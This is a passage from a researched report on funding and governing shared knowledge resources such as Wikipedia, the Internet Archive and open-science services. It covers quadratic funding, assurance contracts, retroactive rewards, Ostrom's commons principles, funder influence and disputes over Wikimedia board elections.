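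The revised formula makes it harder to gain matching money by donating from many accounts, but it also penalises a common kind of honest donor, one who gives to a single project. In October 2025 Gitcoin used the revised formula, capped each project's match and matched only gifts of at least $1 from people who had passed an identity check. A software project called Recon said that it ranked fifth for donations but 28th for matching money. In Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), an organiser replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had qualified, and that four of those came from people who had given to nothing else. The formula would treat someone who gives once a year to Wikipedia or the Internet Archive, and to no other project in the round, much like those four donors.

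Buterin and colleagues suggest the method for news, because a government could support journalism without picking the outlets. But the original formula would match accurate and inaccurate work alike, so a political faction could set up its own "fact-checker" and collect matching funds by asking ten thousand supporters for $1 each. Rewarding agreement between groups would help, as it does in Community Notes, but would also cut the income of an accurate fact-checker that one camp dislikes. Buterin and colleagues also discuss letting people pay to reduce a project's award, which would let that camp cut the fact-checker's income further.

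### Assurance contracts

Some people don't give because they expect others not to, in which case their own money would be wasted. An assurance contract removes this risk by collecting pledges only if the total reaches a target, as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter does. But a campaign can still fail because everyone expects it to, which leaves nobody with a reason to pledge.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed that the organiser should also pay everyone who pledged if the campaign misses its target. Suppose a shared newspaper archive would cost $800,000 and is worth $100,000 to each of ten libraries. The organiser asks each for $80,000, will build the archive only if all ten agree, and promises $5,000 to each library that pledges if any of the others refuses. One library's gain then depends on the others as follows:

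| | All nine others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **It pledges** | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| **It refuses** | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is better whatever the others do. All ten therefore pledge, and the organiser never has to pay the $5,000.

Laboratory groups have behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which these refund bonuses increased the supply of public goods. In 2021 they and Tabarrok reported that bonuses could raise the success rate of campaigns by half or more, and that paying them only to early pledgers worked as well as paying them to everybody. But subjects in such experiments know exactly what the good is worth to them, and Tabarrok, who helped test the method, also invented it.

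The organiser in the example also needs to know what the archive is worth to each library. Tabarrok considers people who each value a good at somewhere between nothing and $1, with only the person knowing the amount. Even if the good costs nothing to make, an organiser who wants the most profit will choose terms under which the campaign fails half the time.

The method also works less well as the number of users grows. The organiser profits only when exactly the required number of people pledge, because each pledge is decisive only in that case, and this becomes less likely in a larger crowd. Tabarrok's formula gives an expected profit of about $2 from a hundred such people, who together value the good at about $50, and only about $20 from ten thousand people, who value it at $5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts can't raise much money unless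 the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. A service that a few dozen universities rely on might be able to identify them, but an encyclopedia with a billion readers can't.

### SCOSS and the library pledge

Libraries already pool money for shared services through the Global Sustainability Coalition for Open Science Services (SCOSS), which began in 2017. According to EIFL's *Help support vital OA and OS infrastructures*, the SCOSS board examines each applicant's usefulness, costs, governance and plans, then asks libraries and research funders to support the chosen services for three years. Each service has a funding target but collects its own money, and there is no bonus if it misses the target.

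SCOSS mainly saves its members work. One board examines each service so that hundreds of institutions don't have to do it separately, and a small library could not afford to do it alone. By late 2025, 352 institutions in 26 countries had pledged money to 19 services, and SCOSS (2025) put the total raised at more than €7.4 million. Any library can still use the services without paying.

The results vary by service. The Directory of Open Access Books and its partner OAPEN reached their three-year goal of €505,000 in about 18 months with the help of 89 institutions, an average of about €5,700 each, according to DOAB's *SCOSS Campaign*. African Journals Online had only €145,867 of the €630,000 it wanted by May 2026, well over a year after its campaign opened, according to SCOSS's *Helping secure the vital infrastructure on which open science depends*. It mainly benefits authors and readers in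 Africa, while SCOSS depends on institutions elsewhere that have money to pledge.

Services also have to keep their supporters when the three years end. The University of Melbourne's *SCOSS (Global Sustainability Coalition for Open Science Services)* notes that the university now funds the directories of open-access journals and books directly. It doesn't mention direct funding for Sherpa Romeo, a guide to publishers' copyright rules that the university supported in the same pilot as the journal directory.

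The pledges average less than €1 million a year for all the services together, or about 4 per cent of what the Internet Archive spends. The Open Journals Collective (2026), a newer scheme, has grown faster, raising $2.6 million from libraries for its first year to support 278 journals that charge neither readers nor authors. Libraries may find journals easier to fund because they already have budgets for them.

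### Pay for past results

It is easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be. Optimism, a company and community that run a network built on Ethereum, used this idea to reward free software that people already depended on. Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, report that four rounds paid out more than $100 million in Optimism's own digital tokens, with $1.3 billion reserved for later. Recipients included programming tools and L2Beat, a site that publishes data on networks like Optimism's.

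A small group of judges, called badgeholders, divided the money. The community chose them for their reputation, each had an equal vote, and a code of conduct covered conflicts of interest. Optimism changed the voting rule in each of the first four rounds, and every rule had faults. The first rule took the square root of each judge's votes for a project and added up the results. According to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), two judges with different favourites could each gain by trading votes. If each judge put 100 votes on their own favourite, each project received 10 units of credit. If both split their votes equally between the two projects, each project received about 14.

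The third round used the median of the votes a project received, which stopped one enthusiast from raising its award very far. But extra support could lower an award. If three judges give a project 50, 100 and 100 tokens, the median is 100. If two more judges then give it 10 each, the median falls to 50 and the award is halved. Briman and colleagues recommend a more complicated median that avoids this.

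*Retro Funding S7*, by cerv1.eth, explains that Optimism asked its judges in the seventh season to vote on formulas for measuring a project's impact instead of on the projects themselves. These formulas, which are based on how much people use a project, would suit a popular encyclopedia better than an archive of pages that few people open.

Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* recommended cutting the programme from 16 million tokens to at most 5 million, partly because its long-run effect was still unproven. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* then suspended the programme for at least a year. Developers who had worked in the hope of a later reward had no claim on the reserved tokens, whereas a Carnegie library could at least rely on a council's resolution.

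Paying for past results is appealing for web archives because nobody knows in advance which saved pages will matter. A fund could pay whenever a court or newspaper relied on a saved page. If saving a page costs 1 cent and one page in ten thousand proves important, the reward for that page has to be at least $100 to cover the cost of saving all ten thousand. If the reward comes twenty years later and money earns 5 per cent a year, it has to be about $265. In the meantime, the archive needs a lender who believes the fund will still exist. Fact-checkers would wait less, since a panel could judge after a year which checks had held up, but they would still have to pay salaries during that year.

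### Who fills the pool, and for how long

Gitcoin's matching money came from software foundations, charities and companies, many of them connected to Ethereum. It kept much of the pool in Ethereum's currency, so the amount available rose and fell with the currency's price. In October 2025, Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reported $300,000 of matching money and $36,657 in donations from 1,286 donors. Quadratic funding in the previous round had drawn $95,278 in donations, though more projects took part. In *gtc retrospective*, Gitcoin's founder, Owocki (2026), wrote that the market for such funding tools had "completely evaporated" as investors moved to AI.

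A levy on AI companies could fund a matching pool more reliably, but it would not keep each recipient's income steady. Buterin's figures for Gitcoin's sixth round show that a computer security group's match fell from $15,704 to $5,728 in one round, even though the formula counted a third of each donor's previous gift to soften such changes. A newcomer that campaigned on social media received a fifth of the pool. The newsletter Week in Ethereum News lost only 14 per cent, so publications with regular readers may do better, but even a cut of that size could force a small archive to lay off an employee.

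Foundation grants often have the same fault. OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning messy data. Its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) reports that funders increasingly prefer defined projects with milestones and are unlikely to provide the $140,000 to $160,000 a year needed to keep one general developer.

An assurance contract fits better when the need is a single sum. The Internet Archive could seek pledges for an endowment of about $5 million, which by the earlier estimate would pay to replace its existing drives indefinitely, and promise to return the money if the campaign fell short. Pledgers would have to trust the Archive to return, say, $4 million that it could still use. An independent trustee could hold the pledges until the campaign ended, and a foundation could guarantee the refund bonus, which it would pay only if the campaign failed.

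## Who controls the money and the institution

People who pay for an archive or an encyclopedia can influence what it does. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) provides some of the best evidence on how a community keeps control of something it shares. It compares pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that users had run for generations with others that had failed.

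### Eight features of lasting commons

Ostrom found eight features in the commons that lasted. The rules made clear who could use the resource and where it ended. They suited local conditions, and people who took more also gave more. Most of those who lived under the rules could help to change them. The users, or guards who answered to them, kept watch. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Members could settle quarrels quickly and cheaply. The government let them organise themselves. In large systems, small groups handled local matters inside bigger groups that handled shared ones. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás checked these features against 91 studies in 2010 and found them well supported.

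The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg adapted this research in *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014). Because people have to produce knowledge before they can share it, the three also examine why people contribute and how the work shapes the community. Copyright law gives almost every new text an owner, so a knowledge commons needs licences that waive part of the owner's control. Outsiders can read an article without using it up, so the three do not assume that a commons must exclude them. They study the right degree of openness case by case and do not use Ostrom's principles as a test that every commons must pass. A "no" in this table is therefore a reason to look for trouble but does not prove that the institution will fail.

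| Principle | Wikipedia | Internet Archive | C2PA, the provenance coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: rules settle who may edit, but anyone may take the text | Partly: publishers dispute what belongs in the collection | Yes: members write the standard, and a list names trusted certificate issuers |
| Costs follow benefits | No: the companies that gain most pay little | No: partner libraries pay, but most users don't | Partly: members and signers pay, but platforms can drop the records for free |
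| Users help to make the rules | Partly: editors write article policies but only advise on who runs the foundation | No: a small board decides | Partly: member companies take part, but most photographers and readers don't |
| Monitoring | Yes: edits are public, and volunteers review them | Partly: staff watch for scraping, but they don't answer to users | Partly: software detects altered files, but nobody routinely checks whether platforms strip records |
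| Penalties that grow | Yes: from warnings to permanent bans | Partly: staff can slow a heavy downloader before blocking it | No: a member that strips records faces no penalty |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes: talk pages, noticeboards and elected arbitrators | No: the largest disputes went to federal court | Partly: members can argue in committee, but outsiders can't |
| Freedom to govern itself | Partly: China blocks it, and Russia backs an altered copy | Partly: it operates freely but has no special right to copy web pages | Yes: no government stands in its way |
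| Small groups within larger ones | Yes: over 300 language editions mostly run themselves | Partly: partner libraries choose what to save, but one charity holds most copies | Yes: device makers and publishers guard their own keys under shared rules |

Wikipedia does best, but its self-government has weakened. Volunteers still choose their own administrators, who can delete pages and block users. In May 2026 editors of English Wikipedia elected new ones with 80 to 90 per cent approval each, according to The Signpost, the volunteers' newspaper. However, the Dutch editor Lodewijk writes in The Signpost (2026) that large communities can add rules but seldom manage to rethink old ones, partly because the long discussions discourage newcomers. A discussion with 150 participants counts as well attended on English Wikipedia. A study of 20 million entries in the site's block log, summarised in the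 same issue, found a trend towards longer blocks and vaguer reasons, such as "disruption".

AI companies most strain the principle that those who benefit more should contribute more. In the *zanjeras*, Philippine irrigation societies that Ostrom described, a farmer with two shares of the land owed twice as much work on the dam and canals as a farmer with one.

Whether AI companies pay a fair share depends on which costs they ought to share. As a group, they may already cover the cost of the load they put on the servers, because Wikimedia Enterprise earned more than twice as much in 2024–25 as Wikimedia spent on hosting in 2022–23. But the companies that pay aren't necessarily the ones that scrape, and the hosting bill leaves out engineers' time. The companies' payments came to about 4 per cent of the whole cost of running the encyclopedia, and they paid nothing for the volunteers' work.

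### The paradox of open

Supporters of open licences hoped to weaken large companies' control over knowledge. Instead, the largest companies often gain the most from material that everyone may use, a result Open Future calls the "paradox of open".

If free reference text is worth one cent a year for each person an organisation serves, a school with 500 pupils gains $5 a year and a company with a billion users gains $10 million, under the same licence. The company can also combine the text with computing power that the school can't afford, and sell answers that give people less reason to open Wikipedia.

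In 2014, a collection of 100 million openly licensed Flickr photographs became training data for image recognition. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) recall in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* that critics objected to missing credit, breaches of licence conditions and unethical uses. However, the licences were meant to permit unforeseen reuse.

The paradox doesn't show that openness was a mistake, because the company's copy takes nothing away from the school's. The damage comes from the load on servers, the lost visits and the loss of control over how readers encounter the text. Closing the collection would probably hurt the school more than the company, which could afford a licence. Tarkowski and Valdelli also reject closure, because they think it protects a commons by making it less useful. They are just as critical of leaving everything open and hoping for the best,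 an approach that worked while search engines sent readers back.

They worry more about influence than money. They say Wikipedia could become a "dark commons" that AI systems rely on and readers never see, while a few companies decide how people find out what is true. Their main precedent is the collapse of Stack Overflow, and they say any knowledge commons that does not act will follow the same path. That goes too far, since Wikipedia's volunteers have other reasons to write. But Wikipedia is still losing readers. They report that human traffic was 11.7 per cent lower on average in the first five months of 2026, and that May's 12.4 billion page views were the fewest in any month since the foundation began collecting this data in 2015.

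### Open Future's plan for 2030

Wikimedia CH, the Swiss association that supports Wikipedia, commissioned the July 2026 white paper. Tarkowski, of Open Future, wrote it with Valdelli, of Wikimedia CH. They want Wikimedia to help build and run its own AI tools by 2030 with developers of "public AI", meaning systems that are open to everyone and under democratic control. The tools would have to send readers back to Wikipedia so that it kept gaining editors and donors. Apertus, an open language model that the Swiss government funded, is a possible partner.

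The plan would also require companies that use Wikimedia's work on a large scale to credit their sources visibly and give something back, though not necessarily money. A company could, for example, report which questions its users ask and which answers they rate badly. This would cost little and help volunteer editors find missing or incorrect articles. Wikimedia would also seek a place in the bodies that write technical standards for AI agents. One of them, the Agentic AI Foundation, had only large technology companies as founding members.

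The AI tools are the weakest part of the plan. Tarkowski and Valdelli accept that no Wikimedia organisation could build a leading model on its own, and they give no budget. They suggest that the Wikimedia Endowment provide the initial funding, but it could safely spare only a few million dollars a year. Readers would also need a reason to choose these tools over assistants from much richer companies.

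The white paper proposes that several organisations share the cost so that no single funder has "sole influence over the direction of the mission". That is a sensible aim, but the paper leaves open how the partners would divide money and settle disagreements. If one partner supplied most of the computing power, it could have the final say in practice, however they split the budget.

### How funders gain control

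Funders seldom need to give orders, because managers who fear for their budget may adjust in advance. In January 2020 the US National Archives admitted that it had blurred President Trump's name on protesters' signs in a photograph of the 2017 Women's March that it was displaying in its museum. Its own managers had decided to do this to stay out of a political controversy. It apologised and took the picture down. No evidence was lost, because the image was on loan and was not one of the agency's records, but the case shows that a record-keeper can, without being asked, shield the government that pays it. Governments can also punish more openly. Trump dismissed the head of the National Archives in February 2025, months before Congress cancelled the money for public broadcasting.

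A technology company's influence is harder to prove. In 2017 New America, a think tank in Washington, expelled a research group led by Barry Lynn soon after he praised a European fine on Google. Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, The New York Times reported. Google denied any part in the decision, and New America blamed Lynn's conduct, but New America's president had earlier emailed Lynn to warn that he was endangering funding for others. Meta's influence on fact-checkers was more routine. It did not pay them to rate politicians' posts, and they lost their income from Meta's American programme when the company ended it.

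In 2012 the Stanton Foundation, a major donor to the Wikimedia Foundation, funded an editor at Harvard's Belfer Center through Wikimedia. The Stanton Foundation's director was married to the centre's director, and the editor added the work of the centre's scholars to Wikipedia articles. Volunteers objected, and in 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation's director, Sue Gardner, conceded that Wikimedia had handled the arrangement badly. Volunteers could check the edits because Wikipedia keeps a public history of each article.

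A faction can also take over without paying anyone. On Croatian Wikipedia, right-wing administrators slanted articles on history and used the rules on neutrality and sources to silence editors who disagreed, according to a 2025 study by Viktorija Car and Dijana Šobota that The Signpost summarises. The edition's public history recorded what they did, but the administrators themselves had the power to correct it. A small, self-governing edition therefore needs an outsider who can step in, though that outsider could also abuse the power.

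### Caps, earmarks and public contracts

*Mining the commons*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, argues that a few AI companies could steer Wikipedia by threatening to stop paying. Among other remedies, it proposes a cap on the share of the budget that any one client or industry may supply. The Wikimedia Foundation's 30 per cent limit on commercial income is not such a cap, because a single company could supply the full 30 per cent. A cap on each client would not reduce the foundation's income today, because even a customer that had paid everything Wikimedia Enterprise earned would have supplied only a small part of that income.

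A cap would be much harder on small organisations. Suppose an archive earns $100,000 from its members and limits each outside funder to 20 per cent of income. If a company offers it a grant of $100,000 a year, it can accept only $25,000, a fifth of the resulting $125,000. The archive stays independent but does much less than it could. It would do better to accept the whole grant, spend $25,000 and save the rest. If the company left after a year, the savings would cover that $25,000 a year for three years. This works only if the funder lets the archive save the money.

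Staggered contracts would also weaken a client's threat to leave. If five companies each sign for five years and one contract ends each year, only a fifth of the income is up for negotiation each year.

*Mining the commons* says paid access is fair in itself but becomes enclosure when the terms are opaque, concentrated in a few hands and agreed without real community oversight. Enterprise's terms are largely secret, and publishing the contracts would let volunteers see whether a company had received anything besides data. Some companies might refuse to sign a contract that would be made public. A public price list would deter fewer of them and still rule out many private favours. Crossref, the registry of scholarly articles, already publishes its fees.

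The essay also proposes reserving income from AI companies for Wikipedia's smaller language editions. Split among 300 editions, Enterprise's profit for 2024–25 would come to about $13,000 each. If only thirty editions shared it, each share would cover several salaries in many countries. But the foundation could cut its existing grants to the same editions by the same amount, so reserving the income would help them little unless the foundation also kept those grants at their present level.

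Funders should not pay for Wikipedia articles by the page. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite editors of four African-language editions who estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In September 2025 the administrators of Greenlandic Wikipedia closed it, saying that AI-generated text was harming the language. It would be safer to fund training, digitised sources and better editing tools. AI developers also have a reason to support this work, because a small Wikipedia is often the only structured source of text in its language.

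### Reserves and the right to start again

Crossref and other research services have committed to the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure, which Geoffrey Bilder, Jennifer Lin and Cameron Neylon first published in 2015. Under these principles, the people who depend on a service take part in governing it. The service keeps a reserve large enough for a year's operations, uses short-term grants only for short-term work, and charges for services, not for data. It also publishes its software and data so that others could restart it if it failed or stopped serving its users.

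The Wikimedia Foundation probably meets the standard for reserves, but the Internet Archive falls far short, with only enough money for about two weeks at the end of 2024. An institution with so little in reserve can hardly refuse a funder's conditions. But donors who see a large reserve may ask why they should give, as Wikipedia's British critics did.

Volunteers have successfully used the right to copy a reference work and restart it elsewhere at least once. Internet Brands bought Wikitravel, a travel guide that volunteers wrote under a free licence. Many of them grew unhappy with the site's advertising and technical upkeep, and in 2012 they took the text to Wikivoyage, which the Wikimedia Foundation agreed to host. Internet Brands sued two of the volunteers, but Wikivoyage opened as a Wikimedia project in January 2013 and still exists.

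Restarting Wikipedia would be much harder, because the new site would need the readers and donors as well as the text. The right to copy the text covers propaganda as well as protest. Supporters of the Russian government used it to copy Russian Wikipedia and alter the articles to fit state laws and narratives.

Copyright is a greater obstacle than cost to rescuing the Internet Archive. At mid-2026 prices, drives for one copy of everything it holds would cost about $3.2 million. A rescuer could perhaps raise that, but the Archive can't give anyone else the right to publish works it doesn't own.

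Anyone can copy C2PA's specification, but its force comes from the list of trusted certificate issuers. A rival group could publish its own list, but that list would have no effect until browsers, cameras and platforms used it.

### Who may stand for the Wikimedia board

All these safeguards depend on who can change them. At the Wikimedia Foundation, that power belongs to the board of trustees, which also approves the budget and appoints the chief executive. The board fills five of its twelve seats itself, and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales holds one. Volunteers and Wikimedia's affiliated groups vote on candidates for the other six, but their votes are only recommendations. The foundation's bylaws mentioned community voting until December 2020, when the board replaced it with a vaguer "nomination process", as Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) recount in *The election that isn't*.

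By October 2025, affiliated groups had shortlisted six candidates for two seats on the Wikimedia Foundation's board. On 1 October the board adopted a review policy whose criteria included whether a candidate might create reputational risk for the foundation. Two days later, and five days before voting began, it removed two of the six. One of them, Lane Rasberry, said the board had cited a lack of experience in community decision-making. The other, Ravan Al-Taie, had faced press criticism over her posts about the war between Israel and Hamas, and said the coverage had distorted and mistranslated her words. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025), an independent account, called the removals unexplained. More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia groups signed petitions for one or both candidates, and many promised to boycott the vote, but turnout was roughly the same as in earlier years.

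Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* that in July 2026 the board proposed stricter rules on who may stand for election. Candidates would need an account at least four years old, fluent English, and two years' service within the past six in one of several listed posts. These include arbitrators, stewards (volunteers with technical powers across all the projects), leaders of affiliates with full-time staff, and directors of organisations at least a tenth of the foundation's size. An editor who had written articles for twenty years without holding a listed post could not stand. The board asked for comments, and a reader of the newspaper pointed out that the board already expected to revise the draft.

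The board has fair reasons to be careful, since trustees oversee more than $200 million a year and checking candidates before a vote is better than rejecting a winner afterwards. But the proposal would narrow the choice for seats that are supposed to represent volunteers. The board presumably fills some of the qualifying posts, such as adviser to one of its own committees, which would let current trustees help decide who may replace them. The requirement for fluent English would also shut out many editors of the small editions that AI money is supposed to help.

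James Heilman, a former trustee whom the board had removed a decade earlier, suggested that elected volunteers, bound to secrecy, should decide who is eligible to run for the board. They could see the results of confidential checks, and the board would no longer choose who runs against its own members. The board might not agree to give up this power. In 2024 volunteers voted for a charter that would have given a new council a share in decisions, but the board opposed it and offered its own plan instead, as The Signpost reported at the time.

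The foundation's American employees voted to unionise in September 2026, by 158 to 14, after it declined in July to recognise their union without a secret ballot, according to the union itself (Wiki Workers United, 2026). More than 1,200 volunteers had signed each of two petitions supporting the union. American labour law obliges the foundation to bargain with its employees over pay and conditions, but it has no legal duty to bargain with the people who write the encyclopedia.
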